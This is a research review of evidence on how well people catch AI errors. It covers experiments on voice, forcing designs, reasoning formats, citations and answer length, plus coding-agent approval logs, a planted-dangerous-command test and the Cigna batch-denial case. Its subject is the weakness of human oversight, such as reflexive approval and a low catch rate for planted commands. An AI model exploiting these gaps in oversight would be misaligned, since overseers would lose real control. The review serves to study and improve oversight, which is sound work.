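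A larger trial compared text and voice directly but studied well-being. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), 981 people completed a month of daily use with text, an "engaging" voice or a "neutral" voice. The two voices would be useful for testing whether a warmer manner makes people miss more errors, but they were also designed to differ in content. According to a companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the researchers instructed the model to focus on accurate information in the neutral voice and to express feelings in the engaging one.

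None of these studies of live voice modes measured whether people caught errors. Lavnikevich's small voice experiment included wrong answers, but it used prewritten replies and tested the effect of delay.

### Separating the explanations

The results make most sense if speech has two separate effects. It makes information seem somewhat more credible or appealing, even when people can also read it, as in Cohn's experiment. It also makes errors harder to find when the answer is long and people can't go back over it, as in the experiment by González and colleagues. The first effect could come from human likeness or social presence, and the second from being unable to reread the answer.

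Human likeness and social presence are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. An audiobook narrator sounds human without seeming to talk to the listener, and a robotic voice that answers questions can seem like a conversation partner. Anderl and colleagues found no more social presence with voice than with typed chat, so it is not specific to voice.

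An experiment could separate the explanations by giving six groups the same answers at the same pace and changing one thing at a time:

| Group | What changes from the group above |
|---|---|
| Text that stays on the screen | Starting point |
| Text that vanishes word by word | People can't reread |
| Robotic voice reading a document aloud | People hear the words |
| Human-like voice reading the document | The voice sounds human |
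| Human-like voice replying to the person's question | The answer is part of a conversation |
| The same reply with a transcript | People can reread again |

Every answer should have a correct and an incorrect version, and some answers should be much longer than others. Participants would accept or reject each answer and point out any errors. A memory question afterwards would show whether people who accepted a wrong answer forgot the error or remembered and believed it. The robotic voice would have to be as easy to understand as the human-like one, or the comparison would also test fluency.

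Each group would have to judge about 350 wrong answers for the experiment to detect a fall in the share accepted from 40% to 30%, and more if people differ a lot in how readily they accept wrong answers. Researchers would also need a different way to record whether people check spoken answers. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) notes that researchers can count clicks on a screen, whereas people dealing with a voice assistant's mistakes repeat or reword their questions, or raise their voices.

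### Supervising an AI by ear

A transcript should help an overseer find errors in a long answer if they read it before deciding. The best evidence is that people were better at judging answers when they read a passage than when they heard it, though that experiment had no group that did both. A transcript probably won't remove the credibility that a voice adds to an answer, because people in Cohn's experiment rated spoken answers as more accurate even with the text in front of them.

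Where a screen isn't practical, the assistant should speak briefly. One claim with one sentence of evidence worked as well spoken as written, and the overseer could ask for more. Gaiser and Utz recommend that smart speakers always name their source or offer several answers, and suggest that telling the listener when sources disagree might help. In the experiment by González and colleagues, about half of the people who heard bare answers and made useful comments wanted the voice to change with the system's certainty. That would help only if the system's certainty matched its accuracy. Requiring approval on a screen is safer for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, because the overseer can reread the amount and the recipient.

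Some overseers always listen to answers instead of reading them. *Say It My Way* (2026) describes how blind people check the answers of an AI that describes camera images. Some touched the object or asked a second AI tool, and some asked a sighted person about high-stakes items such as medication. They checked less often when the AI was reading text aloud, and one trusted it to read packaging because "the app would not invent information". A transcript is still useful to a blind overseer if a screen reader can move through it sentence by sentence, because the overseer can return to a doubtful detail without hearing the whole answer again.

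## Experiments on interface changes meant to improve error-catching

Designers who want people to catch more of an AI's errors can make them think harder or make checking easier. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes remedies that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from those that explain the system or how certain it is. According to *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), explanations alone have sometimes led to more appropriate reliance, but in many experiments they made little difference to accuracy or increased overreliance. Several of the remedies below are therefore meant to change how people use explanations.

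### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions so that people think about them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring an alternative hypothesis before a doctor accepts a diagnosis.

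Later work on AI advice often starts from the experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think*. People saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. A quarter of the time it overlooked the worst ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The researchers analysed data from 199 people and tested three forcing designs:

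- People made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- The advice stayed hidden until people clicked a button to see it.
- The message "AI is processing the image" appeared for 30 seconds before the advice.

They compared these with designs that showed the advice and explanation at once, and with no AI at all.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
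| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: also picked the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI did on the same questions. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The reduction in overreliance was statistically significant only for the choice of which ingredient to remove. For the complete swap, agreement with wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance.

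Overall accuracy did not change, which suggests that forcing also made people accept correct advice slightly less often. A rough estimate from the averages is that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% with forcing.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. But people saw only about 130 wrong suggestions with each design, which is too few to rank the designs or show that the 30-second wait helped by itself.

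Forcing made the system seem more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in either ratings or effects, although *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes a sharper trade-off, in which users gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Buçinca and colleagues found that higher trust went with worse performance when the AI was wrong, but that could mean trusting people follow more advice whatever the interface.

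The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing cut agreement with wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the others, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is weak, because both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The groups differed more clearly in their ratings. People who enjoyed mental effort more trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others rated both about the same.

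*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers at Beijing Normal University found a similar pattern among 1,000 students using ChatGPT. A general willingness to think mattered more than wanting to know whether the AI was right about a particular subject. The study was about scepticism, so it doesn't show who benefits from forcing.

Later experiments partly support cognitive forcing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation meant to make them think, or no explanation. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. Swaroop and colleagues had people solve puzzles about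 prescribing medicine to aliens. Those who decided before seeing the AI's suggestion overrelied on it less, but the difference was large only under time pressure.

Because forcing takes effort, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only for the few decisions where it is likely to improve the outcome. Srinivasan and Thomason similarly used their forced pause only when trust was very high.

### Questions from the AI

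An AI can also prompt people to think by asking them questions about its advice. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared this with five other kinds of support in an experiment on choosing meals to manage diabetes, with 18 participants for each kind. Participants made each of 20 choices alone, reconsidered it after seeing the AI's suggestion, and reconsidered it again with the added support.

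Making people answer first did not protect them well from the AI's bare suggestion. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%).

After seeing the AI's questions, people were more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. Displaying the AI's confidence had a similar effect. Text explanations, highlighted pictures and charts of past performance did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI. Asking people to rate their own confidence and the AI's, which is also a forcing design, made no significant difference either.

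The paper contradicts itself about the effect of questions, so that result needs to be replicated. One passage reports that questions improved reliance, but a later one reports that they made reliance worse and improved accuracy. The test for accuracy found no significant improvement (p = 0.302). The text also reports that trust fell significantly after the questions, but the results table shows the significant fall for the performance charts and a non-significant fall, from 5.67 to 5.28, for questions. Every group also got a third chance to answer, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time.

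People rated the questions lower than text explanations for ease and usefulness (3.85 compared with 5.44). Some participants also lost confidence in the AI for good reasons. One complained that it kept mentioning pizza "despite there very clearly being no pizza on the plate". Lower trust isn't always a bad result, because an overseer who trusts the AI less after noticing such a mistake is doing the job properly.

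Questions can also increase overreliance. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) reports that repeated questions often helped designers fix flawed inputs to a design tool, but sometimes made them think the AI knew something they didn't. An overseer might drop a valid objection for the same reason. Asking the same question about every recommendation would avoid hinting at the answer, but people might soon stop reading the question.

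### Reasoning that is easier to check

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. If effort affects that choice, people should catch more mistakes when a display makes them easier to find.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether interactive formats help people check an AI's reasoning. Each of 125 students checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems, and nine of the solutions contained a planted error. One group read the reasoning as plain text. The others saw it as steps with navigation buttons, as lines resembling computer code, or as a diagram. The three interactive formats also had coloured numbers and a summary of the problem.

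| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps found | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Steps with buttons | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, but the interactive formats did not differ significantly from each other. No two of the four formats differed significantly in time, so the interactive ones did not seem to take longer. Students also rated the interactive formats higher. Because the formats changed several things at once, the experiment can't show whether the buttons, colours or summary helped most.

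The experiment's main weakness is that nine out of ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. The figures for finding faulty steps are more convincing, because being suspicious of every solution doesn't help a student find the wrong step. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether these formats make people reject good answers. The paper also prints the same overall test result for both kinds of accuracy and for time, which is probably a mistake in at least two cases, so the separate comparisons with plain text are a better guide.

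In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong compared six static ways of presenting reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve maths, factual and logic problems, kept only the problems it got right in every format, and planted errors in some of the reasoning. Fifty people then looked for errors.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms | Chosen as favourite |
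|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Step by step | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Step-by-step text was best for locating errors and had the fewest false alarms, while the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did poorly on both. Each person looked for errors only once in each format, so the counts are small. For example, false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% could be two and five out of 26, and chance could easily produce that difference. The difference between step-by-step text and the plan format in locating errors is harder to explain by chance.

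Lim and colleagues emphasise that people's opinions of the formats did not match their performance. The mismatch is clear for the plan, but less so for the format that splits a problem into smaller ones. More people chose that format than any other as the best for locating errors, and it ranked second on that measure. Its weakness was false alarms, which take up an overseer's time and could lead them to reject right answers.

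Plain reasoning did worst in one experiment and best in the other, possibly because Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues presented it as a series of paragraphs, while Lim and colleagues showed separate steps. A single chain of clearly separated steps may be easiest to check, because a plan or template adds text that people also have to read and relate to the solution. Participants in both experiments reviewed finished solutions and could not ask the AI about a doubtful step.

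### Answer length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an answer's length affects how well people catch errors in it. Twenty-four professionals judged GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test often used in hiring. Each answer contained an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers left the analysis unchanged but made the conclusion wrong.

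| Length | Wrong answers caught (95% confidence interval) | Right answers accepted (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13 to 42%) | 72% (53 to 85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36 to 71%) | 81% (72 to 88%) |
| Long | 31% (17 to 49%) | 80% (54 to 93%) |

People did best with medium-length answers, but the intervals overlap. There were also only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, or two to three per length on average, and the errors in the medium answers may have happened to be more obvious. The researchers grouped the answers by length afterwards instead of writing short, medium and long versions of each one. They also didn't measure reading time. The longest answer was only 150 words, so the experiment provides no evidence about the much longer answers chatbots often give.

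The study does show how readily people accept a confident conclusion. Readers could have caught these errors without outside knowledge, because the analysis contradicted the conclusion. One participant noticed "a switch at the end", but many deferred to the conclusion. Friedman and colleagues suggest displaying the reasoning and conclusion separately to make contradictions easier to see.

### Citations

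Citations let people check an answer, but they can also make it look reliable to people who never check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links to relevant web pages, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

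Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although valid citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Some of the statistical tests treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave around ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The answers with citations also arrived slightly later, so the citations weren't the only difference.

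People rarely used the links. Each citation appeared as a number, and people had to hover over it with the mouse to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who got citations did it at least once. Hovering counted as checking in the experiment, even if the person didn't open the page.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they chose when to check, so they may have checked because they already trusted it less. Suppose sceptics would rate their trust in an answer at 5 and everyone else would rate theirs at 8. If only the sceptics check, the people who check will report less trust even though checking changed nobody's mind. Ding and colleagues also treat checking as a sign of low trust in their own theory.

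But checking probably lowered trust for some people. The researchers randomly assigned people to get valid links or random ones, and people could only tell which kind they had by looking at the address. If random links lowered trust compared with valid ones, some of those who looked must have reacted to what they saw. Asking a random half of participants to check the links before rating an answer would show how much of the difference comes from checking itself.

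The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did, and its results were more encouraging. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers. Citations may therefore improve decisions if they lead people to useful evidence, but higher trust in a cited answer doesn't show that anyone has looked at the evidence.

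### Matching each claim to its evidence

When a chatbot links to a whole paper, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that breaks a chatbot's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and points out claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

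Twenty-six researchers questioned a language model about scientific papers and then edited text it had written, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but neither their confidence in their edited text nor the amount they edited, which the team used to measure reliance, changed significantly. Participants liked the idea of PaperTrail's detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the screen and made the tool harder to use.

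Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people became more cautious but kept relying on the model to avoid a demanding task. This is plausible because participants had limited time. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of error-catching. The team counted the character changes needed to turn the original text into the edited one. Correcting a wrong number might change one character, while rewriting a sentence for style might change fifty. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people fix a few important errors without noticeably changing this measure, or led them to make more edits that fixed no errors. Counting the unsupported claims left in the final text would have been more informative.

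### Effects and costs

Interface changes that reduce overreliance can take extra time without improving reliance overall. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe earlier work that found this when uncertain words were marked or the direct answer was withheld. The earlier work also found that a simple, permanent disclaimer could be effective.

None of the experiments summarised in the table used voice. In the experiments on PaperTrail and on trust in citations, people questioned a live language model. The evidence that other interface changes help people catch errors comes mostly from forms, pictures and finished text, and may not apply to a conversation in which the AI can defend its mistakes.

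| Remedy | Ratings | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice | Time and effort | Tested in chat or voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, asking for advice or waiting for it | More complex; no significant change in trust | Lower | Probably slightly lower | 30 seconds per question for the wait | No |
| Questions from the AI | Less easy and useful than text explanations; effect on trust unclear | Lower, but the paper is inconsistent | Higher, but the paper is inconsistent | Extra questions to consider | No |
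| Interactive reasoning | Higher than plain text | Fewer errors missed | Hardly tested | No significant change in time | No |
| Separate steps instead of a plan and solution | Slightly less popular | Fewer errors missed | Fewer false alarms, possibly by chance | No clear evidence | No |
| Medium-length answers | Not measured | Possibly lower | No clear change | Not measured | No |
| Citations | Higher trust, even with random links | Lower in one experiment | Higher in one experiment | People checked under 10% of answers with citations | Chat, for trust |
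| PaperTrail | Lower trust and usability | Not measured directly; no clear change in editing | Not measured directly | More information on the screen | Chat |

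## Logs, case reports and surveys from AI tools in use

Most of the experiments asked people to spend a short time judging invented cases, with little at stake for them. Programmers who use coding agents, by contrast, supervise AI as part of their daily work. Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and many ask permission first. The companies that make them can count how often users approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions, but they rarely know whether the user decided correctly.

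### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Anthropic published the figure to justify an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, and made that check the default on several plans in August 2026.

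Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how behaviour changes with experience. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent figures from almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to make public. In the table, a turn is one request from the user and the work the agent does in response.

| What users did in Claude Code | How often | Source |
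|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Rejected a plan the agent proposed | 39% of plans | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Let the agent run without any approvals | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Interrupted the agent while it worked | About 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic, February 2026 |
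| Interrupted the agent while it worked | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Corrected or rejected the result, or reported a failure | 45.7% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |

Users of Claude Code therefore approve nearly every step but object to nearly half of the results. They don't seem generally passive, although the developers in SWE-chat are early adopters and may be more demanding than most.

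### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate may mean that the agent proposes sensible commands. Suppose one command in 100 is harmful. A careful user might reject it and two others she finds clumsy, while a careless user rejects three at random. Both approve 97%, but the careful user always stops the harmful command and the careless one stops it 3% of the time. To tell them apart, someone has to know which commands were harmful. A log could show a regulator that every command went to a person for approval, but not that the person exercised the oversight Article 14 describes.

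Habit could also explain the figure. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, and Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding company Cursor, warn that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Both companies were introducing a replacement for frequent prompts at the time, so they had a reason to emphasise this explanation.

The design of the prompts may also be at fault. A tool that asks before every command, harmless or dangerous, gives people little reason to expect that the next prompt matters. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people look harder at some requests than at others, but it isn't a clean comparison of two designs, because a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting one is a normal way of asking for changes.

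The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that people allow without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If those actions counted as approvals, the rate would be higher.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a harmful command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

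This is much better evidence of how often people catch errors than an approval rate is, because the researchers knew the right answer was to reject. It still may not show how often people catch errors in ordinary work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so a dangerous command threatened nothing of theirs, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

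The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people stop reading as prompts accumulate. Participants in Snyder and colleagues' queue experiment also relied more on the algorithm as the session went on. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. The test used only one kind of prompt, so it can't show whether a slower or clearer one would have helped.

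### What changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, especially for software, which people can test before releasing it.

The same figures have less encouraging explanations. Claude Code required approvals by default, so new users may have used automatic approval less partly because they hadn't changed the settings yet. When an agent doesn't stop for permission, people have more opportunities to interrupt it, and they have to interrupt where they would once have clicked "no". Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have worked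 differently from the start.

Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. The 17% figure is the only one in these logs that comes close to measuring the effect of latency, but it combines slowness with other complaints. Some users probably interrupted because a long wait made them suspect a fault, as it did some of Tan's participants. Counts of interruptions also don't distinguish those made out of impatience from those that prevented damage.

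Baumann and colleagues also scanned the code that developers kept. When the agent had written more than 99% of it, the code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent both contributed and 0.12 when the developer wrote everything. Yet developers objected to the agent's work about equally often in all three situations. Frequent objections therefore don't guarantee that developers catch security flaws, perhaps because most objections concern whether the program does what the developer wanted.

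The scan doesn't prove that weaker oversight caused the extra vulnerabilities. Developers may hand over different kinds of projects to an agent, and the scanner recognises only certain patterns. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code and 56% when they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could mean that the agent's code was better or that developers checked it less. Approval rates are ambiguous in the same way.

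### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that human review of claims was very brief at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system, which is much simpler than a language model, compares each claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepts for each diagnosis. Former employees said that company doctors denied the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files.

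Internal Cigna documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Doctors did not necessarily look at each claim. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about 10 seconds, which leaves no time to look at them individually.

The interface made this possible by letting a doctor deny many claims with one electronic signature, without seeing the records needed to find a mistake. Two former doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A forced pause before signing would have helped little, because the doctors had nothing to check.

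But the interface followed from a business decision. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the work on the system, said that reviewing every denial individually would have required many more doctors. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as some of the claims. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. If these accounts are right, the case is poor evidence of automation bias, because the doctors could have missed errors just by following the procedure, even if they didn't trust the software too much.

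One patient's appeal suggests that a longer review isn't always enough either. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

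Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In a later statement, quoted by Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said only "a small subset of services" goes through the system. In a 2025 court filing, Cigna denied that PxDx is an "algorithm."

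The report led a committee of the US House of Representatives to ask Cigna for documents, and ProPublica reported that several state and federal regulators were also examining the practice. Patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge found no genuine dispute that the claims of three plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Those three plaintiffs could no longer challenge the use of the system.

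The judge let other plaintiffs pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them. Their insurance plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary, according to Mondaq. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage doesn't settle who is right. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

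None of the published figures show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Muney said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and a simple rule could be right most of the time. The documents are strong evidence that doctors did very little individual checking, but weak evidence of how many errors they missed.

Short times are even harder to interpret when they include waiting as well as reading. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents submitted to software projects. The median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for accepted fixes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones, and 49% of acceptances came within an hour. Reviewers may have accepted fixes quickly because they were good and simple, or because they didn't read them closely. An hour is long enough to read a small change carefully, so these times aren't comparable with 1.2 seconds.

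### What people report about their own checking

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action that an agent might request. 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

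Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely than the others to approve its actions without close review. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing the finished code can miss a harmful action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace there.

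Developers who inspected diffs, which mark the changed lines, were less likely to approve four of the riskier action types without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That fits the experiments in which students found more errors when the AI's reasoning was interactive. However, developers who inspect diffs may simply be more careful.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. It seems unlikely that learning about an incident made people careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the gap.

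The respondents were volunteers recruited online who described their own habits. They may have understated how often they approve things without reading them, since most people want to seem careful. The planted-command test suggests that the problem is at least as serious as they reported, though it involved different people and a different measure.

Wu and colleagues also cite the 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. A survey of this kind can't show which came first, although people often take the result as a sign that trust in AI weakens judgement. Confidence may lead people to think less about an answer, or people may have become confident because they use AI for tasks where it rarely fails and needs little checking. People who report less critical thinking also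 don't necessarily miss more errors. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to give the same people answers with known mistakes.

### Saying and doing

Penn State News' *Q&A* describes focus groups about ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia held by Yongnam Jung and S. Shyam Sundar, who developed the MAIN model. Participants liked having human-like conversations with ChatGPT, and Jung said that this increased their trust in it. But they said they were sceptical of its information because it didn't provide references as Google and Wikipedia do.

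Sundar called the study very small and preliminary, and said most participants came from higher education, where people had heard many warnings about generative AI. The study suggests that conversation and references influence trust, but it can't show how much, or whether either changes what people accept.

In experiments by Anderl and colleagues, people found the chatbot more credible than the kind of source they said they trusted most. People's stated scepticism about ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to whether they will believe its answers, since they can sincerely distrust it as a source and still believe a particular answer.

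The same caution applies to references. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations raised trust although people rarely looked at them. A company that added references, as the focus groups advised, might therefore remove a reason for doubt without getting many more people to check.

People can also describe their own behaviour accurately. The developers in Wu's survey reported approving actions without close review, and the logs and the planted-command test are consistent with those reports. Survey questions about a specific habit seem more useful than questions about how far someone trusts AI.

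### The missing field experiment

None of these logs, case reports or surveys measures how many errors people miss with different latencies, chat formats or voices. The closest evidence from a live service, the comparison of streamed and instant answers on compar:IA, covers how visitors voted but not whether they noticed mistakes. The workplace evidence therefore supports the finding that people often approve an AI's output without much checking, but it doesn't support any specific claim about delay, chat or voice.

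A company could fill this gap by randomly assigning users to different interface designs and planting harmless errors. For example, half of a coding tool's consenting users could see an ordinary permission prompt, and the other half a prompt whose approval button is locked for a few seconds. Both groups would occasionally see a dangerous command that the software would never run. If each person saw one such command and the study was the size of Anthropic's, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 13.6% to about 20%. The company would also need to record how many users switched the prompts off and how many safe commands were rejected, because a locked button might only make people say no more often.
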